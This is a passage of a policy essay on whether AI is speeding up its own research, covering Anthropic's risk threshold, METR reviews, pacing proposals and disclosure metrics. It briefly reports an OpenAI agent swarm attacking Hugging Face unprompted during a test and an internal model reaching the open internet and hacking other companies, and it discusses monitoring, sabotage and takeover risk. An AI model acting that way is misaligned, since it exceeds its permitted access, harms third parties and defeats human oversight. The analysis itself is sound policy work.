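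| Size of the speed-up | Twofold | Fivefold | "Substantial", with no number |
| Baseline | Expected pace without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended pace seen without it | 2024 | Historical rates, with no years given |
| How long it must last | One year, observed or expected | Several months | Not stated |
| Whether AI must be the cause | AI must plausibly explain a substantial part | The model must cause it | AI must have produced it |
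| Who judges | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google DeepMind |
| What follows | Closer monitoring, stronger security and more safety testing | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a safety review of large-scale internal use |

If a company's pace doubled every year, it would reach Anthropic's threshold after one year and OpenAI's after about two years and four months. OpenAI attached a much heavier consequence to its threshold, but a company that reached it would already be making as much progress in a month as it used to make in five.

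### Anthropic's threshold through 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey had weaknesses, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. If it had seen only the report, it would probably have disagreed.

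METR also criticised the argument for focusing on full automation. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept the objection that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work. A company that watched only for a model able to replace its researchers would miss that earlier speedup.

Anthropic rewrote the threshold before its next report. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new wording among the changes since February. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse than the old wording but acceptable.

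The August report covered models up to 15 July, and Anthropic concluded that none of them met the threshold. According to Webull, it was less sure than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic publicly claimed a speedup of less than twofold. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

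METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to call the figure roughly two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both judgements can be true because Anthropic intended the threshold as an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed it.

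The August report also shows that one of Anthropic's two tests can suggest a minor advance when the other suggests a larger one. An internal model called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent.

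Anthropic's published estimates then rose, according to thezvi, to at least 1.5-fold in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic made its next disclosures in the documents for its planned share offering, which must warn investors about risks. On 26 October it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it admitted that this had already occurred, and said it "may imminently meet" its threshold. It had not yet designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

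METR published its study of Anthropic's pace three days later. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the study with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed".

On 9 November Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The card concerns one model, whereas Anthropic based the determination on its overall pace and what it expects from future models.

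Outsiders can't check those expectations. Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish said the company's promised report on its pace would also cover where it stood relative to the policy and new safety measures. Anthropic hadn't published that report when it released the Mythos 5.2 card.

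### Whether the pace has doubled depends on the wording

A threshold of exactly double the old pace is more precise than the measurements. Anthropic's old pace was about 13.6 points a year on its capability index, so double that would be 27.2. The 1.9-fold pace falls 1.4 points short, and the margin of error for a single model on Epoch AI's similar index can be more than four times that gap. The 1.97-fold pace that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures would fall short by less than half a point.

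The choice of statistical method makes a bigger difference. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate from the index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumed the difficulty of test tasks was distributed, and that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Even a careful reading of the index therefore can't show whether Anthropic was above or below two.

The result also depends on the baseline. The figures below describe the same company in October 2026 and come from published estimates or calculations based on them.

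| Anthropic's pace compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Its own earlier pace | 1.9 |
| Its own earlier pace, if Mythos Preview was a one-time jump | 1.4 |
| The industry's usual pace | 1.7 |
| The pace it would now have without AI, if AI explains 80 per cent of the acceleration | 1.7 |

The last comparison is arguably the closest to Anthropic's wording, because the policy refers to the pace expected without significant help from AI. If AI explains 80 per cent of the acceleration, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 times the old one before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. But Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly explain a "substantial part" of the doubling. That condition would be unnecessary if the baseline already accounted for every other cause, which suggests Anthropic means a baseline closer to the old trend.

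The requirement to beat the fastest earlier progress could raise the threshold further. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025. If those factors alone had raised the pace to 16 points a year for long enough to count as extended progress, Anthropic would need 32 points a year to cross the threshold, instead of 27.

It is no easier to determine how much of the speed-up came from AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about this, and that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The policy's terms "plausible" and "substantial part" set a fairly low bar, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met despite this disagreement. If the policy required proof that AI caused most of the doubling, Anthropic could probably have waited much longer.

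The standard of proof alone can determine whether a company has to act. Researchers thought the July models could plausibly have crossed the threshold but probably had not. That finding would have required action in the summer from a company that had promised to act on a plausible crossing, but not from one that had promised to act only on a likely crossing. None of the published central estimates in the table reaches two, so Anthropic's decision in November seems to depend heavily on the word "expect", together with whatever the unpublished evidence adds.

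### One-time gains and slow starts

A limit on speed alone can flag the wrong company. Suppose one company adopts a new research agent, and its pace jumps to 2.1 times the old one and stays there. Another company's pace grows by 25 per cent a year. The first company crosses the limit at once, although it has stopped accelerating. The second takes about three years to cross it, and after five years is progressing three times as fast as at the start.

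Anthropic's condition that the trend must point to greater acceleration deals with the first company but doesn't catch the second any sooner. The word "expect" can help with the second company, because a good forecast made a year ahead would bring the warning forward to about the end of the second year. But both clauses rely on prediction instead of measurement, and Anthropic has admitted that it has been late to notice acceleration even after it had happened.

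Late warnings are a problem if safeguards take time to build. If a company's pace doubles every year and it starts an 18-month security project only when it reaches the twofold line, it will be progressing almost six times as fast as at baseline when the project is finished. Anthropic's plan allows for this in principle, since Rodriguez says it would have the main measures in place by the time the company reaches the line.

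Some of those measures may not be ready in time. Anthropic wrote in its log of changes to its safety roadmap that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, one security option, were feasible within one to two years. It thinks powerful AI may arrive in that period. It still planned to complete the first phase of its work on these networks.

### What a company commits itself to

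Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are safe, including attempts to read their internal workings. It aims for its own testers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.

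Monitoring of this kind suits the danger Anthropic described to investors. It warned them that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic may lose track of processes that people then struggle to understand or control. According to UA.News, Anthropic doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering policy changes to preserve human control.

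But none of these plans requires Anthropic to slow down. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it said it was "evaluating the implications", though a commitment made in advance should have settled more of them already.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to leave open the consequences of crossing a threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the share-offering document as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't succeed. On this reading, Anthropic is telling investors that it needs the same development that is supposed to trigger extra caution.

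That conflict is also the best argument for setting thresholds early. A company deciding in the middle of a race will find reasons why a particular speed-up shouldn't count, which is harder if it has already written down what counts. thezvi thinks companies should honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless. He accepts that they sometimes need to relax a rule, but wants much stronger evidence if they do it when they are close to crossing the threshold. But he expects companies will treat their rules as "serious but not literal", and so might excuse a harmless crossing or act on an obvious danger that the definition doesn't cover.

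Anthropic's threshold has had some effect even though it carries no duty to slow down. The company had to estimate its pace repeatedly, and METR had a specific claim to test. Comparing the public and private versions of the August report against the threshold showed how much the phrase "less than a factor of 2" had left out. Google DeepMind's test would be harder to check, because only Google DeepMind can decide whether a 1.9-fold speed-up is "substantial".

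A company could keep those benefits and reduce disputes over small differences in the estimate by setting different requirements for different levels of evidence. If a doubling were plausible, the company could be required to commission an outside review and start building any safeguards that take a long time. If a doubling were likely, it could also have to limit how much research AI does without human approval. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would have been enough to require the review and the work on safeguards, whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

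## Why policymakers need the trend before they choose measures

Governments can bind every AI company at once, whereas a company's own threshold binds only that company. But governments act slowly, and a rule that suits today's pace may be useless by the time it takes effect. The case for establishing the trend first has four premises: measures take time to work; different measures suit a steady pace, a one-time speed-up and compounding; policymakers can tell from the trend which of these is happening; and they can learn the trend early enough to matter. The first two premises hold up well, but the other two are only partly true, and that affects which measures should wait for better evidence.

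### How far AI gets while a rule takes effect

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Some safeguards also take a long time to set up after politicians agree on them. In their September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical protections can take years to establish.

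Suppose a government decides on a rule today and needs 18 months to draft it, consult on it and give companies time to comply. The table shows how much progress AI would make in those 18 months, measured in months of progress at today's pace.

| Time from today | Steady pace | Pace doubles once, today | Pace starts at today's rate and doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 7 |
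| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| 18 months | 18 | 36 | 32 |
| 36 months | 36 | 72 | 121 |

For the first six months, compounding is hard to distinguish from a steady pace. By the time the rule takes effect, compounding has brought almost as much progress as a one-time doubling of the pace, but AI is then improving 2.8 times as fast as today and still speeding up. If the government needs another 18 months to replace the rule, AI makes as much progress in that time as it would in 36 months at today's pace after a one-time doubling, and in about 90 months under compounding.

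Compounding isn't always more urgent than a one-time speed-up, though. If the pace grew by only 25 per cent a year, three years would bring 51 months' worth of progress at the original pace, and a one-time doubling would produce more total progress for more than five and a half years. Policymakers therefore need to know both whether the pace is rising and how fast.

### Matching the measure to the pace

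A rule might require an outside audit every year. If the pace of AI research doubles once and then holds steady, each audit has to cover twice as much progress as before, and auditing every six months solves the problem for good. But if the pace doubles every year, the first audit covers 17 months' worth of progress at the original pace, the second 35 and the third 69, so no fixed interval works for long.

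A rule could instead require an audit after a set gain in capability, whatever the date. That works until AI improves faster than auditors can assess it. If they need three months to audit what is now a year's worth of progress, they can keep up until AI is improving four times as fast as it is today. Beyond that, audits have to get faster or companies have to slow down.

The right measure also depends on what is causing the speed-up. A cap on chips works well if the loop strength is below 1, because progress then slows once compute stops growing. If the loop strength is above 1, the acceleration can continue on the chips companies already have, so a rule would have to limit how companies use those chips. Limits on the use of AI in research would slow a company whose speed-up comes from AI, but would do little to slow one whose speed-up comes from paying for larger training runs.

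So a chart of progress can't support the third premise by itself. Policymakers also need to know how fast compute is growing and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR's estimate that AI explains most of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that limits on internal use would slow that company. The estimate doesn't show whether a cap on chips would be enough, because nobody knows how strong Anthropic's feedback loop is.

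Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, but suggests that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay misuse by outsiders, but it wouldn't weaken the feedback loop, because the company's own researchers would still be using the model.

The table matches seven measures to the situations they suit. The lead times are rough judgements and assume that nobody has prepared in advance.

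| Measure | When it fits | Lead time | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of acting late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | At any pace, with more frequent reports as it rises | Six months to a year | Paperwork and some risk of leaked secrets | Governments choose every other measure with poor information |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | At any pace | A few months if voluntary, a year or more by law | Fees and staff time | Nobody independent can check what companies report |
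| Security rules | At any pace, but stricter if it doubles or compounds | One to two years, longer for isolated networks | Money and slower research | Thieves or rogue AI systems may already have copied a model, which nobody can undo |
| Limits on internal use of models | When AI causes the acceleration and people are losing oversight | Months if evaluators are in place, otherwise a year or more | Slower research, including research on safety | AI has already built successors that people don't understand |
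| Agreed pacing | Under compounding, or briefly after a large one-time speed-up | A year or more, because competition law may stand in the way | Delayed benefits and a smaller lead over companies outside the agreement | The eventual slowdown has to be much sharper |
| Compute limits | When progress is too fast but the loop can't sustain itself | One to three years | Idle data centres and less AI for everyone | The chips already installed may be enough to continue |
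| International agreements | When several countries could reach compounding | Several years, much of it for verification | Diplomatic effort and limits that rivals may evade | Rivals race each other or threaten to strike first |

Lead times can be much shorter when companies cooperate. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and by November the company had begun working with them.

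### Weighing false alarms against delay

Whether a government should wait for better evidence depends on how the last two columns compare. Let *p* be the probability that progress is compounding, *F* the cost of imposing a measure needlessly and *L* the cost of not having it when it is needed. On average, acting now is cheaper if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If missing security rules would do nine times as much damage as unnecessary ones, a 10 per cent chance of compounding is enough to justify them. If a needless compute limit would do as much damage as a missing one, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent to justify a limit. A policymaker who puts the chance at 30 per cent should therefore start on security rules and hold off on limiting compute. New data that raised the estimate to 60 per cent would change the decision about compute but not the one about security.

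Nobody has reliable values for these costs, but the calculation suggests that trend information is worth most for expensive measures, and that policymakers rarely need to wait for it before adopting cheap ones. Audits are probably cheap. Dean Ball estimates in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that a public company's financial audit costs, on average, less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue, a figure he got from an AI tool's analysis of official filings. Audits of AI companies might cost more at first, because auditors don't yet have settled standards like those in accounting.

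There is also more agreement about the less burdensome measures. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They were split on whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

### If the trend becomes clear too late

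The fourth premise is the weakest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call the problem the "evidence dilemma": by the time people are certain that an intelligence explosion is coming, it will be too late to prepare. They compare this to buying home insurance after the fire has started.

The earlier example shows how much progress AI can make while a government waits. A pace that doubles every year would take about a year to stand out from the normal variation in public capability scores. If the government starts work on its 18-month rule only then, AI makes 81 months' worth of progress before the rule applies, compared with 32 if it starts immediately. At a steady pace, the same delay adds only 12 months of progress.

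Governments would have even less time in Chan and colleagues' scenario, where the pace rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. A rule that was begun at full automation and took 18 months to make would arrive just after the pace had risen tenfold.

That scenario depends on a return to research above 1. Chan and colleagues use central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, but the 90 per cent interval for one area runs from 0.4 to 2.7, and progress would fade at the low end.

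CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that hosted the workshop Toner and colleagues wrote up, concluded that experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works. More data may therefore not settle the argument, and it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. CSET still wants governments to have better indicators, because the existing ones are patchy.

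These are strong objections to waiting for proof, but the trend is still useful. A government can write an expensive rule now and put it into force only if the evidence becomes more worrying. Suppose it spends the year of uncertainty preparing, and needs three more months once compounding becomes clear. AI then makes 24 months' worth of progress before the rule applies, instead of 81. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of preparation, with governments activating measures as evidence emerges. Eth and Davidson, in their paper for Forethought, also propose watching for early signs and putting robust safeguards in place before AI research is automated.

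### Measures that work on any path

Policymakers can also respond to uncertainty by choosing measures that don't depend on the trend. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) favour policy options that perform well across a range of plausible trajectories.

Their security analysis shows why this is attractive. AI research agents already have the access of a trusted employee to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future AI systems. Protecting those agents is worthwhile even if AI never speeds up research much. Sarma and colleagues also found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement comes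 from AI's own ideas. This information would also be useful however much AI speeds up research.

A separate RAND paper starts from the same uncertainty but focuses more on American power. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its "Freedom of Action" strategy, under which the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. The country would develop ways to verify possible agreements, get better information about AI development at home and abroad, and write emergency plans.

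The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes more specific proposals. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The centre would write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid capability gains and help lead a consortium on verification technology. Clark (2026) argues for such a programme in *Import AI 468*, saying that outcomes will be worse if governments have fewer options.

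But measures that make sense on every path are usually mild. Reporting, security and emergency plans would help a government respond to compounding, but they wouldn't slow it down. Limits on compute or on the pace of progress might, but a government would regret them if progress turned out to be steady. Governments can therefore use RAND's approach to decide what to do first, but they still need to know the trend for harder choices, such as whether to impose these limits.

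### Whether the cause matters

One argument for tracking only what AI can do, and not how it got there, is that a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether people or AI found its training method. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues partly from what AI can do. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

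This is a good reason to tie safety requirements to capabilities, but the pace of research still determines the deadline for meeting them. If a dangerous ability is ten years away at today's pace, it is five years away if the pace doubles once and three if the pace doubles every year. The same ability can also do more harm if it arrives sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one at a time.

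The cause of AI progress also matters for human oversight. If AI does more of the research, people may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI could then pass its faults on to its successors. Buying more chips can make AI just as capable without handing the research over to AI.

Ball worries that policymakers will make the opposite mistake and treat every use of AI in AI research as a danger. In Hyperdimensional in November, he compared this to how part of the climate movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. AI companies rely on AI to monitor their agents, strengthen their security and study how models work, so banning its use in AI research would also hold back safety research. And the abilities that make AI dangerous in biology or chemistry could lead to new medicines and materials.

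He still supports laws to keep people in control of AI companies, along with embedded evaluators, audits, strong security and public reports of worrying incidents. In February he opposed prescriptive safety standards because he doubted that officials could design good ones. He thought that a step change and an intelligence explosion were both real possibilities, and that this uncertainty was the most important fact for policymakers.

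Ball's objection is a good argument for narrow limits. Under such limits, a company could let AI write code and run experiments while people choose the goals and approve each new training run. But this might not be enough if progress compounds while people remain nominally in charge, because they would have to approve larger changes in less time, and governments would also have less time to act. In that case, a limit on pace would add something that a rule requiring human approval doesn't.

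### The dispute over pacing

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to slow AI development, though they don't call for an immediate halt. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

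A policy summary by Chan and colleagues gives policymakers three priorities: find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. It suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. It also recommends developing ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them. It warns that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except a favoured one.

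Amodei has moved further towards supporting limits. In 2023, he thought slowing down made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By September 2026, he had concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

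Anthropic committed only to taking in evaluators, because coordinated limits require other companies to take part and, in some cases, the government to help with legal obstacles. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time. Sam Altman backed the call to pace AI development and said OpenAI would also take in evaluators.

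In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. But he now proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the most advanced AI. By full recursive self-improvement he seems to mean something close to AI developing its successors without meaningful human control, so the speed limits and the general pacing address different dangers.

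Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, is more pessimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond a federal law and that companies should remain liable for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate, and objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small.

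The US government has accepted some of the milder measures but not a slowdown. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after Amodei's first essay, President Donald Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* attacked the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later in September, the White House set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. It also reached a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

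Those steps make sense at any pace, so Washington could take them without deciding whether progress is compounding. But a speed limit has to be harsher the longer governments wait. Suppose critical capabilities are 60 months of progress away at today's pace, and a government wants to delay them by one year. If its speed limit begins in 18 months, it has to cut the pace to about half, whether the pace has doubled once or is doubling every year. If the limit begins six months later, it has to cut the pace to a third if the pace has doubled once, but to about a seventh if it is doubling every year.

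## Who holds the data, and how it could be reported

The figures that would show whether AI research is compounding are mostly in the accounts and computer logs of a few companies. Outsiders can test released models, estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, and estimate spending on research compute from public filings. They can't see models that a company keeps for itself. They also mostly have to guess how much compute went into recent models, because many leading companies stopped publishing that figure in 2024.

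AI companies know much more than outsiders. They can look up how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents, and how far their best internal model is ahead of their best public one.

But as far as outsiders know, nobody has measured some of the most important quantities, even inside the companies. One is how much more research a team does when it gets a slightly better model, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest part of the loop to measure. They also point out that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. That makes it hard to convert growth in spending into growth in research effort. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or directing a research programme.

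### Three lists of what to measure

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily research, and four from information about how a company is organised. Many of the metrics concern oversight more than speed. For example, companies would track how much AI-written code and analysis turns out to be faulty, and count the times AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour.

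Three of the metrics are especially relevant to compounding. One is the capital share, the fraction of a company's research spending that goes to compute. If AI takes over work from people, this share should rise. Companies can calculate it with little extra work because they already keep the necessary accounts for budgets and taxes.

The capital share is also an ambiguous sign of automation. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $2 billion on salaries and everything else, which gives a capital share of 67 per cent. If it spends another $2 billion on running AI agents, the share rises to 75 per cent. But the share rises just as much if the extra money goes on a larger training run, which may have nothing to do with automation. Changes in chip prices can also move the share.

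A breakdown of compute by use would distinguish the agents from the training run. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much compute goes to training, evaluation, experiments, internal AI assistants and customers. If only internal use doubles, the company is probably automating more of its research, but if customers' use doubles too, the company may simply have grown. Software could label each job when staff submit it, though companies organise their work differently and might not use the same categories.

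The third metric is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which depends on the size of the models a company tests. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. A company could honestly report either number for the same invention. Efficiency can also improve without the best models getting better. For example, reaching 50 per cent on a test might take less computing power each year while the top score stays at 75 per cent.

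Cunningham and colleagues built their list by working out what data is needed for each term of the loop condition. The biggest gaps they found are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is divided between inputs, and how much AI contributes directly to research, such as the share of technical advances it produced. To fill the first gap, they want companies to disclose the training compute of models made since 2024.

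The division of spending matters because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by spending on each. Suppose that in one year a company's staff doubles, its experimental compute grows 3.3-fold and the inference compute it uses for research grows 100-fold. If experiments cost twice as much as staff, research effort grows about 2.9-fold when inference takes 1 per cent of the budget and fourfold when it takes 10 per cent. If efficiency triples over the same year, the return to research is about 1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

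In the method based on company spending, the same share also helps determine how strongly research effort responds to better AI. So this unpublished number affects two of the three terms in the loop strength.

Toner and colleagues based their list of indicators for CSET on a July 2025 workshop. They judged three indicators both especially valuable and easy to collect soon: AI's performance on tasks that take people a long time, companies' own measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions. They also suggest comparing the compute given to AI-designed experiments with that given to human-designed ones, which would show how far managers trust AI's research taste. They offer a usable definition of AI's contribution as the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author.

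Most of these figures describe automation and can't establish how strong the loop is. The table separates them.

| Figure | Who asks for it | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed capability | All three groups | The return to research, and how capability responds to efficiency if companies measure at several scales |
| Research spending by input | All three groups, in different detail | The return to research, and how research effort responds to better AI |
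| Research output with a better model and the same compute | Cunningham and colleagues | How research effort responds to better AI |
| Share of advances that AI produced | Cunningham and colleagues; Toner and colleagues | Automation |
| Capital share | Chan and colleagues | Automation, though larger training runs also raise it |
| How researchers spend their time, and what AI may do without approval | Chan and colleagues | Automation and oversight |
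| Gap between internal and public models | Toner and colleagues | How out of date the public record is |

Automation figures are still worth having, especially for judging whether people are losing control of the research. But Chan and colleagues warn that automating one last human task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures.

### A quarterly report in six numbers

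Governments could get a useful estimate of loop strength without a company publishing all of this. The sketch below combines parts of the three proposals into six figures that a company could report every quarter.

| Figure | Reason to report it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score of the best internal model, with the date training finished | Shows the pace without the delay before release | The company trains for the test, or picks a convenient finishing date |
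| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, measured at two fixed scales | Needed for the return to research | The company leaves out post-training, or the compute for generating training data |
| Research spending on staff, data, training, experiments and AI agents | Shows how much weight each input should have | The company moves costs between categories, or sets an artificial price for using its own chips |
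| Growth in the quantity of each input | Separates extra research effort from changes in prices | Headcount includes people who do no research, or counts a beginner and a leading scientist equally |
| Extra research done with the newest model compared with the one before | Measures how research effort responds to better AI | The company tests only the kinds of work at which the new model excels |
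| Share of a random sample of advances that AI originated | Gives warning that AI is moving from assisting to leading | Many trivial advances hide the few important ones |

The comparison between two models would be the hardest figure to produce and probably the most useful. A company would randomly assign teams to use either the new model or its predecessor for a few weeks, and give every team the same amount of compute. Suppose the new model scores four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If each point raises research output by 9 per cent, as in the calibration described earlier, teams with the new model would get 41 per cent more done. At the threshold of about 15 per cent per point, they would get 75 per cent more done. A trial with enough teams might distinguish those results.

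Companies may not want to run such a trial. Some developers refused to give up AI for METR's trial, and a company competing with others has a stronger reason not to slow its own researchers. It could limit the slowdown by running the trial just before it gives everyone the new model. It would still be hard to judge how much research a team had done in a few weeks.

Suppose the figures imply a return to research of 0.8 and a 12 per cent gain in research per ECI point. If capability responds to efficiency as strongly as in the earlier calibration, a factor of 6.5, the loop strength is 0.8 × 0.12 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Analysts could repeat the calculation for each new model and check whether the result is approaching 1.

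A quarter's gain in capability would usually be smaller than the margin of error for a single model, so readers would have to compare whole years. Spending and compute can change much faster, so quarterly figures on them would be more informative.

Companies also have reasons to make the numbers look higher or lower than they are. Toner and colleagues note that a company may share information selectively to attract investment, and Chan and colleagues worry that one might understate automation to avoid regulation. Fixed definitions would help with both problems, and so would giving an outsider the right to inspect the underlying records.

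### What the law requires

No law discussed in the three proposals requires anything like this report. California's SB 53 requires each large AI developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets round oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks that apply to internal models. Both laws therefore cover AI systems that do research inside a company. But IFP, the think tank that wants more money for the government's AI centre, found that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research.

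A company could therefore comply with both while keeping its pace, spending and use of AI agents secret. According to IFP, neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 53 does protect some whistleblowers, and it might cover an employee who reasonably believed that automated research was creating a catastrophic danger, even if the company had broken no law.

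The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which would help analysts estimate algorithmic efficiency. Toner and colleagues found that the code of practice for general-purpose AI reveals little about how far companies have automated their research. They add that the Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which could include the most important research models at American companies.

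Two bills introduced in the US Congress would require more reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to covering research automation directly. It would require reports about internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced a month later, would require confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither bill's description includes the spending or efficiency figures needed to estimate loop strength. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the government would learn that a model can speed up research, which is already clear at Anthropic, but not by how much.

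IFP supports legally requiring companies to disclose their risk management and incidents, but opposes legally requiring them to publish the research metrics. It would rather have employees and industry bodies press companies to publish the metrics, and points out that openness used to be normal. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed research in 2022 on how capability grows with compute and data. Competition has become much fiercer since then, so persuasion alone seems unlikely to bring that openness back.

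### Evaluators inside the companies

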